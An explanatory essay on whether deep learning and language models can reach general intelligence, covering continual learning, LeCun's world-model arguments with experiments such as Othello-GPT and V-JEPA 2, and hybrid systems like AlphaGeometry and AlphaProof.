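AI Engineer (2026) lists three places where a language model system could keep what it learns: the text in its context, an external memory such as notes, and its weights. The first two don't change the weights, so they avoid catastrophic forgetting, and they already work to some extent. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) treats a long series of lessons as a single text for a transformer to read.

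Long contexts use a lot of memory because a transformer stores numbers for every token to use when processing later ones. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) warns that this store can grow larger than the model itself. For example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 0.33 megabytes per token at normal precision. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the store would outgrow them after about 430,000 tokens. Baseten sells AI infrastructure and has a commercial interest in specialised models, but its arithmetic is correct.

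Keeping notes takes much less compute than retraining a model. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model write short memories and longer documentation after each task. The memories stay in its context, and it looks up the documentation when necessary. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, half of them reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that takes 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could shorten the notes and carry on from there.

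According to the post, its numbers are made up and current models are not very good at writing or using such notes. One model kept bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations. The proposed remedy is to give a model's notes to a fresh copy and reward the model according to how well the copy does on similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for length. The post reports no test of this idea.

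Notes suit facts better than skills. Byrnes points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the teenager would not understand most of them. This is less of a problem for a language model, which already understands most established subjects. An office's filing rules or a client's preferences usually involve familiar ideas, so a note may be enough. Notes probably aren't enough for a job that depends on judgement built up over hundreds of slightly different cases.

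Retraining can teach a model new skills, but mostly ones that many users share. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed describes how the software company Cursor collects data from many users of its code-completion tool, then updates the model in one large batch. He accepts that this is a form of continual learning. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data, and most situations don't produce enough data for a batch.

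### Changing the weights during use

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with two changes. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when the network trains on a new example. He would also have the network keep adding units with random weights and retain the useful ones.

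The two-task example shows why both changes could help. Fixing the weights at 1 after training on A would protect that task but prevent the network from ever learning B. Adding a unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, solves this. The unit outputs 0 on A and 1 on B, so giving it a weight of 2 raises the answer on B from 1 to 3 and leaves the answer on A unchanged. In a real network, the hard part is finding such a unit among billions of possibilities.

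The evidence for this cure is incomplete. In a 2024 *Nature* experiment by Sutton and his colleagues, a network learned 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary backpropagation, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, because the network gradually lost its ability to learn. Regularly replacing a few little-used units prevented this decline. But the experiment measured how well the network learned new tasks, not how well it remembered old ones. The claim about forgetting comes from founders describing their company's plans, and they have not yet demonstrated it in a large language model.

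The best direct evidence on forgetting comes from a 2025 experiment by researchers at Meta and Berkeley. They gave a small language model a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any piece of text. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text does. Afterward, the model's score on older factual questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the network. All three methods taught the model roughly the same number of new facts. However, the experiment tested only isolated facts, and learning a job involves more than that.

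Another approach is to train a network to learn well. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the learning algorithm is the root cause of forgetting, and trains a network to find a better one by rewarding it for both remembering earlier tasks and mastering new ones. The resulting algorithm did well on a test in which a system learns to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, but a comparison with methods that start from large pretrained networks showed that it still needed scaling up.

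A group including researchers at Stanford and Nvidia tried a similar idea on language models. They reported in December 2025 that a model with three billion parameters could keep training on a long document while reading it, after earlier training that prepared it to benefit from such updates. It predicted text about as well as a model that stores every token, and ran 2.7 times faster on a document of 128,000 tokens. However, it was much worse at finding a particular detail in the text, and the changes to the model lasted only for that document. The method is therefore a better way to handle long texts, but it does not yet let a model remember earlier work.

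No method is best for every kind of change. When researchers tested several methods on the same sequences of tasks, rewriting the prompt helped models adapt quickly but made them worse at later tasks. Training a model to imitate its own improved answers preserved knowledge well but was poor at correcting outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts but sensitive to unreliable rewards.

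### A matter of principle, engineering or cost

No known principle prevents a neural network from learning indefinitely, because developers can always resume training. The case is stronger against a model with fixed weights and no external memory, because its context is finite and it must eventually lose information. External notes remove that storage limit, but it is uncertain whether they can replace the slow learning of new concepts. Byrnes argues plausibly that they cannot, but offers no proof or direct experiment.

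Getting models to learn most of what an employee learns about a particular workplace looks like an unfinished engineering problem. Models can already use notes, and researchers have greatly reduced forgetting in small experiments. But nobody has yet shown a leading model learning from a few corrections, keeping the skill for months and building further skills on it without losing what it knew before. Partial successes do not guarantee that one system can do all of this.

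Cost will also affect how soon people get such a system. A company can serve thousands of users with one copy of the weights, but a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter model for each user would take 140 gigabytes. Storing only a small add-on for each user would take much less space. The company would also have to check that a model that was safe at release had not learned something harmful since. As long as a better model comes out every few months, notes and periodic retraining may be more profitable even if continual learning works.

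If Sutton and Javed are right, developers may have to discard the weights of current language models, though they would keep deep learning. Javed doubts that developers could simply add his and Sutton's algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he thinks they could use the algorithms to train a new foundation model, and Sutton describes the pair's published algorithm as backpropagation with a continuing supply of new units.

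## Whether predicting text can give a model of the world

Like Sutton, Yann LeCun wants systems that learn from experience, but his main objection is that language models learn about the world only from what people have written. He argues that text leaves out most of physical reality, that planning requires a system to predict what its actions will do, and that a model generating one token at a time accumulates errors until its answer is useless. If he is right, language models have a limit that doesn't necessarily apply to deep learning as a whole.

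### How much of the world text leaves out

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told a conference in Paris that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he supported this claim by estimating how much data each receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes each, has received 0.9 × 10^14 bytes.

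Counting bytes is a crude way to compare knowledge. By this measure, an hour of looking at a blank wall supplies 7.2 gigabytes, more than the text of a large printed encyclopaedia. LeCun replies that repetition makes regularities easier to learn. But people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, and they still reason well about objects and space. They can touch things and move around, so their example casts more doubt on the importance of the amount of data than on the importance of physical experience.

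Writing also contains a lot of physical knowledge. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, compares what a chatbot and a small child say about a glass knocked off a table. The chatbot explains potential energy and stress waves at length, the child says that the glass breaks, and both are right. Models do worse on things people rarely put into words. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in the same article that language models make many mistakes with maps and physical layouts.

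Developers now train leading models on pictures as well as text. Google's Gemini Robotics, announced in 2025, controls robot arms with a model built from a general model pretrained on text and images. Such pretraining is evidently useful for physical work, though these robots are still much less adaptable than people.

### Compounding errors

LeCun has put the argument about errors as a formula in talks since 2023. Let e be the probability that any one step takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that all n steps are correct is then:

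(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-token answer, about a page long, has a 0.7% chance of being correct. LeCun said that this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that e is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. Reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes, which weakens the last assumption. If a model corrects 99% of its mistakes, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of a correct 500-step answer rises to 95%.

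| Mistakes the model repairs | Lasting errors | Chance of success over 500 steps | Chance of success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 step in 100 | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 1 step in 200 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 1 step in 1,000 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 1 step in 10,000 | 95% | 37% |

The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi used voting to correct its language models' mistakes. Without voting, it would have needed an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing, and the models made mistakes much more often than that.

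The last column of the table shows that part of LeCun's argument still holds. Errors compound even when a model repairs most of them, though more slowly, so the repair rate has to keep improving as tasks get longer. Improving it is easiest where a computer can run the code or check the proof. The original formula may be nearly correct for work where nobody can tell for months whether a step was wrong.

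The problem also affects LeCun's own approach. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains that step-by-step predictions of continuous quantities, such as positions, are especially likely to drift. Choosing from a fixed list of tokens can remove small errors, much as rounding turns 6.98 into 7. LeCun's design predicts continuous numbers, so it lacks this protection.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

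Researchers can test whether predicting sequences produces a world model by using a world so small that they know everything about it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far, such as C5 and D6, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

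After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then tested whether the network represents the board internally. As Othello-GPT processes a game, each layer produces a list of numbers. The researchers trained a second small network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. Probes for an untrained copy of Othello-GPT got roughly 26% wrong.

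A probe can also find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the numbers inside Othello-GPT until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions against that board. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

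Simpler probes that only took weighted sums had got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, which is a form of exclusive-or that no single weighted sum can compute. Weighted sums were enough to identify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the researchers could change the network's moves by adding to or subtracting from its internal numbers.

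Later work found similar records of the current position in networks trained on chess, and representations of place and time in large language models, according to *MetaOthello* (2026). That paper also distinguishes two meanings of "world model". Othello-GPT has a record of the current board, whereas LeCun mostly means a system that predicts what an action would change.

### New York from taxi routes

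Choosing legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it sounds. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

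For a more revealing test, they used Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. From the start and end points of real taxi rides, they generated three sets of routes: the shortest routes, the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and routes that wandered at random. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers to predict the next direction.

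On ordinary tests, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. In 91% of cases, a probe could also tell which intersection that model had reached.

The researchers then drew the map implied by the directions. They started with the real intersections, collected routes from a model, and followed each one turn by turn. Where a route fitted the real streets, they used those, and where it didn't, they added a street. Even the map from the random-route model, which did best on their other tests, had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so the model's faults were not just occasional random errors.

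The researchers showed why this mattered by adding detours. They randomly replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Routes used in training | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% valid | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 96% valid | 52% | 3% | 0% |
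| Random | 99% valid | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so with detours at 1% of turns, about a third of journeys would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first model produce an invalid route.

The last row is just as important. Random routes include examples of what follows odd turns, while perfect routes contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Vafa and colleagues found the same difference in Othello. The network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. What a network learns about its world therefore depends heavily on how varied its training data are. Reinforcement learning may help language models for this reason, since it trains them on situations created by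 their own mistakes.

Even with varied data, the random-route model allowed the same continuations only about half the time when two routes led to the same intersection. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in seating puzzles with three people. It solved every fully specified puzzle, but often gave different answers about what could follow from two sets of clues that meant the same thing.

### Orbits without gravity

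Predicting something accurately is also different from finding the law behind it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

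They then further trained the same network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the planet and its sun. When the researchers fitted formulas to the network's answers, they got a different law for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. They recovered Newton's law in an otherwise similar test that started from the true masses, positions and velocities.

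Liu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the design of the network. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training examples, which trained the network to tolerate small errors in its own earlier predictions. With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

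A third change produced Newton's forces. The researchers let the network see only the last few positions, because in Newton's physics the present position and the one before it determine the next. With a long history, the network could continue the curve without working out any force.

Training a transformer to predict a sequence can therefore produce a physical law, but here it took researchers who already knew what kind of law to look for. The third change would not help a language model, which often needs information from many pages earlier. Both experiments also used small networks trained only on orbits, so they are weak evidence of what a large model can do after training on physics textbooks.

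### Predicting the effects of an action

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. LeCun holds that a system without this ability is hardly an agent. Language models are not directly trained to do this. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that they learn by prediction, and that their training objective has no explicit notion of action.

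Language models can still be used as world models. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called RAP, in which a language model predicts the result of each possible step and a search program explores the most promising sequences of steps. RAP substantially improved performance on mathematics, logic and planning. The survey leaves open whether knowledge learned from text is reliable enough for planning in more complex settings.

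A test from October 2026 suggests that it often isn't. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reports from a strategy game in which civilisations trade, do research and fight. The researchers saved each game, changed one thing, such as the money in a treasury, and continued it with and without the change. The models had to predict the difference. On the main measure, a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0. Roughly speaking, if a change leaves a civilisation 100 coins richer and a model predicts 250, the prediction scores −0.5.

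In the standard version of the test, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by always predicting no effect. Most predicted the direction of a change better than chance but exaggerated its size. Their predictions also shifted about as much in response to dummy changes that should have made almost no difference.

This supports LeCun's second premise as a description of current models, but some of the failure came from not knowing this particular game, which a model can partly make up for by reading. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol extra tools and a manual based on the game's rules and on hundreds of other games, its score rose to 0.13. The highest possible score was only about 0.39, because chance events affect how each game turns out.

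### Prediction in an abstract space

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he designed to avoid wasting effort on details that nobody could predict. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. The ball covers 10 pixels and the fluttering leaves cover 1,000. Each leaf pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by guessing grey (0.5) for each leaf pixel, which gives an unavoidable loss of 0.25 per pixel, or 250 in total. Getting the ball completely wrong adds at most 10, so almost all the loss comes from leaves that the network cannot learn to predict.

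A JEPA predicts a summary of the hidden part of the video instead of its pixels. Training works as follows:

1. A program cuts a video into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, which are their representation.
3. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, sees the whole video and produces representations of the hidden patches.
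4. Another network, the predictor, uses the visible patches to predict the representations of the hidden ones.
5. Gradient steps adjust the first encoder and the predictor to bring the prediction closer to the second encoder's output.

The encoders can leave out the exact position of each leaf and keep the ball's position and speed. But they could also give the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, with no gradient steps of its own, helps prevent this.

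The argument for predicting summaries is weaker for text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, so it never has to predict an average of "cat" and "dog". A video has too many possible next frames to list.

Researchers who work on video also disagree about how much detail a model should leave out. Danijar Hafner led the development of Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system trained to reproduce pixels from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. It then practised inside its own predictions and learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. Hafner says in the article 蒋 adapted that Dreamer 4 also makes its predictions in an abstract space, even though it learns from pixels. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on JEPA, says in the same article that the biggest unknown is how to tell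 whether the information a system keeps is useful.

### From video to a robot arm

The fullest public demonstration of JEPA is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team at Meta released in June 2025. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings and data on the arms' movements. The new predictor takes a representation of the current scene and a possible movement, and estimates the representation of the scene that would follow.

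To control a real arm, the researchers gave the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The system encoded this picture and the current camera image. It then tried out many possible movements in the predictor and looked for those that brought the predicted representation closest to that of the goal. The arm made the first of these movements, and the system started again with a new image. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a video-generating model that Meta tested in the same way.

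Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training recordings. The system moved the arm to a given position every time, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of trials. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials but a box in only 25%. For the pick-and-place trials, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal, so the system did not have to work out the order of the steps. Meta's researchers also reported that the system's predictions became less accurate further into the future, and that moving the camera could disrupt the arm's movements.

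This supports LeCun's second premise, because the system chose actions by predicting their consequences, with very little robot training. But moving a cup a short distance is much simpler than planning in an open environment, and 蒋 notes that it is not clear whether V-JEPA 2's representations are rich enough for that.

### What the world-model companies have shown

According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in early 2026, when it had no product or research results of its own. The closest it had to either was VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun had published in December 2025 with several engineers who later joined him. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which was a useful gain in efficiency but not a new ability.

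AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September, its head of world models said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. The evidence for LeCun's central claim about planning therefore comes mainly from work done at Meta.

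World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, introduced a model in *Atlas* (2026) that generates up to a minute of video from one or more images while the user controls the camera. The model can also reconstruct real places in three dimensions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates scenes that people or AI agents can explore for a few minutes. These systems produce convincing views, but the physics can still be wrong. World Labs, quoted in Transformer, said that Genie 3 and one of its own earlier models show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

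All these systems are deep networks. World Labs calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". "Autoregressive" means that it generates its output step by step, the procedure LeCun's formula was meant to rule out. The company also says Atlas improves with more training computation and expects this to continue.

World models will also need far more data than they have had. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". First-person video of people doing ordinary tasks is much harder to find than text, so companies are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

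## Deep learning as one component or as a research tool

A system that joined a world model to a language model would still consist entirely of deep networks. Some researchers expect general intelligence to need other parts too, such as search procedures, explicit rules or proof checkers, and several successful systems already combine such parts with deep networks. Others think today's models may matter most as tools for finding the method that replaces them.

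### Hassabis's two estimates

In 2018, Demis Hassabis said that deep learning was "definitely not enough to solve AI". According to Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI*, he saw it as "one component" and thought another half-dozen or dozen breakthroughs might be needed. DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat the best human Go players but did not understand language. Hassabis wanted such systems to move on to mathematics, language and logic, and to learn from less data.

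His estimate in 2026 was much lower. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him in January as sure that AGI will need large foundation models (general-purpose networks such as language models). He was unsure only whether they are "a key component or the only component". If pushed, he would guess that one or two more big innovations are necessary. In April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the odds of this at "about 50-50" and named continual learning, long-term reasoning, consistency and some aspects of memory as unsolved.

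Between the two statements, developers combined the training methods of the current paradigm, from pretraining on text to reinforcement learning on written reasoning. They also built single models that handle text, pictures, sound and video, and gave models tools such as web search and the ability to run programs.

Hassabis did not say which of these he would count as breakthroughs, and he may have lowered his estimate for other reasons. But only the tools add a part that is not a neural network. The other additions are ways of training or using deep networks, which then learned much of the mathematics, language and logic he had found missing. Deep learning may still be one component, but it now provides far more of these abilities than his 2018 remark suggested.

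### AlphaZero without its search

Engineers can find out what a part contributes by removing it and testing what remains, which researchers call an ablation. AlphaZero is a good first case because it has only two main parts, a network and a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability, P, and estimates who will win. The search then examines the move with the highest value of:

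Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average result so far of the sequences that begin with this move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position.
- n is the number of times it has tried this one.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.5 and 80 tries, which gives 0.55 + 5/81 = 0.61. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.3 and 19 tries, which gives 0.50 + 3/20 = 0.65. The search therefore tries B next, although A looks better so far. When its time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most. In training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the result of the game, so a better search produces a better network, which in turn improves the search.

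In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, without its search. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead makes a player a ten-to-one favorite. At those ratings, the network alone would beat the full system about once in 200,000 games. The network was still about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Earlier Go programs had used a similar search without a deep network, and the best of them played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed both the network and the search to reach its full strength.

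### The engine and the network in AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system in which a symbolic engine and a language model have more distinct jobs. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to the known facts until it proves the theorem or nothing new follows. If the theorem is still unproved, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

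For example, suppose that AB and AC are equal sides of a triangle, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets stuck, so the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can now work out that BD equals DC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. The engine has no rule for drawing D, and it could have drawn infinitely many other points.

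Trinh and colleagues tested different combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) later tried the same problems with HAGeo, which has no neural network.

| Source of the extra points | Engine | Problems solved out of 30 |
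|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, which wrote the whole proof | None | 0 |
| None | AlphaGeometry's | 14 |
| GPT-4 | AlphaGeometry's | 15 |
| Rules written by people | AlphaGeometry's | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaGeometry's | 25 |
| Random choice | HAGeo's | 25 |
| HAGeo's rules | HAGeo's | 28 |

Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, which would reduce its score to 24.

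The first five rows suggest that AlphaGeometry needed both its engine and its network, but the last two show that it could have worked without the network, at least on these problems. HAGeo looks for points with useful properties, such as a place where three lines meet, and also tries some at random. Duan and colleagues also changed the engine, which is about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point. Some of HAGeo's advantage therefore comes from the engine.

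The table also cannot show how much AlphaGeometry's network depends on its engine for training data. The engine generated that data by deriving the consequences of nearly a billion random sets of starting facts. This yielded 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9% of which needed extra points. Removing the engine from the finished system would therefore leave a network already trained on the engine's output, and the same is true of AlphaGo Zero's network and its search. A full test would also remove the engine or search before training.

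The hand-built parts of a hybrid system can limit what it solves, however good its network is. AlphaGeometry could only attempt problems expressible in its formal language, which covered 66% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the language to cover 88%. They also used a stronger language model and made the symbolic engine over 300 times faster. The system then solved 84% of all the problems, up from 54%.

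Among the problems the language could express, the success rate rose from 82% to 95%. If that rate had stayed at 82%, the wider language alone would have raised the overall success rate to about 72%, assuming that the newly covered problems were no harder than the rest. This increase would account for 18 of the 30 percentage points gained. The language still excludes 12% of the problems, including those on three-dimensional geometry and inequalities.

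### Proof checkers and programs

AlphaProof works in a much broader language, Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests the next steps of a proof and estimates how hard the rest will be. A tree search decides which steps to explore, and Lean carries them out and rejects any that are invalid. During training, Lean also determined whether AlphaProof had succeeded, so removing Lean would have removed both the reward and the final check.

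AlphaProof's training needed far more formal problems than people had written. A language model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. The training could work even if many translations were wrong, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

Hubert and colleagues varied how much search AlphaProof used on past Olympiad problems outside geometry. It solved 33.2% of them with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours, 360 times as much. Its score rose to 58.3% when it generated variations on each hard problem and trained on them before returning to the original, using 500 chip-days per problem.

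More search could not make up for a weak network either. The fully trained network solved about 30% of the problems with 300 search steps, while earlier versions could not match that even with far more steps.

In a simpler arrangement, a language model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the result goes back into the model's text. Counting the primes below ten million, for example, takes only a few lines of code, whereas working out the answer token by token would give the model millions of chances to make a mistake.

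OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 88.9% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with short numerical answers, without a code interpreter and 98.4% with one. GPT-5, which came out a few months later, scored 94.6% and 99.6%, so the interpreter added about half as many percentage points for the stronger model. The interpreter depends on the model to write the code it runs. However, contests like this are designed for people without computers, and the interpreter matters much more for tasks such as analysing a large data set.

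### Two Olympiads

In 2024, DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in the Olympiad as a combined system. Experts first translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini used Python to suggest hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved, and took two to three days on each of the three. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

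A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each entered a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Neither model used Lean during the contest, and both finished within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours on each of two days.

| Year | System | Proofs written in | Problems solved out of 6 | Score out of 42 | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean and a geometry language | 4 | 28 | 29 |
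| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, Google DeepMind | English | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 2025 | Experimental model, OpenAI | English | 5 | 35 | 35 |

The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. The problems the systems failed to solve were all in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

DeepMind's researchers had concluded from their 2024 work that learning in an environment with guaranteed checks was a promising route to reliable reasoning. In a paper published in November 2025, Hubert and colleagues still wrote that the Olympiad "has so far remained out of reach for current LLMs", although this had stopped being true in July. OpenAI presented its own result as progress in general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, without methods designed for the contest.

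The 2025 results show that a gold-level system does not need a formal checker while solving the problems. It is less clear whether a checker helps in training, because neither company published its full method. Deep Think also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering, which is a kind of search.

Harmonic's Aristotle, a formal system, also reached gold level in 2025 by combining a Lean proof search with informal reasoning, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Two other systems that work in Lean, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates.

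Lean has another advantage when nobody knows the answer in advance. Olympiad markers can read six short proofs, but few people can check hundreds of research papers, so OpenAI supplied Lean proofs with many of its 722 manuscripts. Lean may be the only practical way to confirm proofs in new mathematics, although it is now just one of several ways to find proofs for contest problems.

### Marcus and *The Bitter Lesson*

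In his 2022 reply to Alexander, Gary Marcus wrote that if the first AGI were an equal mixture of language models and something symbolic like Cyc, he could claim a "moral victory for neurosymbolic AI". He also praised MRKL, a design from AI21 Labs in which a language model passes some questions to tools such as a calculator. By that standard, a chatbot that runs code is a neurosymbolic system. In July 2025, Marcus argued on his blog that the code tools of o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach.

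The usual reply to such claims comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but the two general methods he recommends, learning and search, overtake it as computing gets cheaper. In chess, Deep Blue's enormous search beat programs that relied more on human understanding of the game. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and surpassed the versions of AlphaGo that had used them. Speech and image recognition followed the same pattern.

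Marcus and Sutton can both cite AlphaZero in support of their views. In a 2018 paper, Marcus counted its tree search as structure that people had built in, while Sutton counts search among the methods that succeed by using more computing. Their disagreement is partly about words. Sutton objects to building in knowledge of a subject, whereas Marcus wants systems to manipulate symbols, which doesn't require much knowledge of any subject.

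The components that are combined with deep learning differ in how much subject-specific knowledge they contain. AlphaZero's search formula contains nothing about Go, although people supplied the rules of the game. A Python interpreter contains no mathematics beyond basic operations, and the language model determines what it runs. Lean's rules of logic are general, but AlphaProof also relied on a large library of human-written theorems. AlphaGeometry's engine consists mostly of knowledge about geometry and is useless for anything else.

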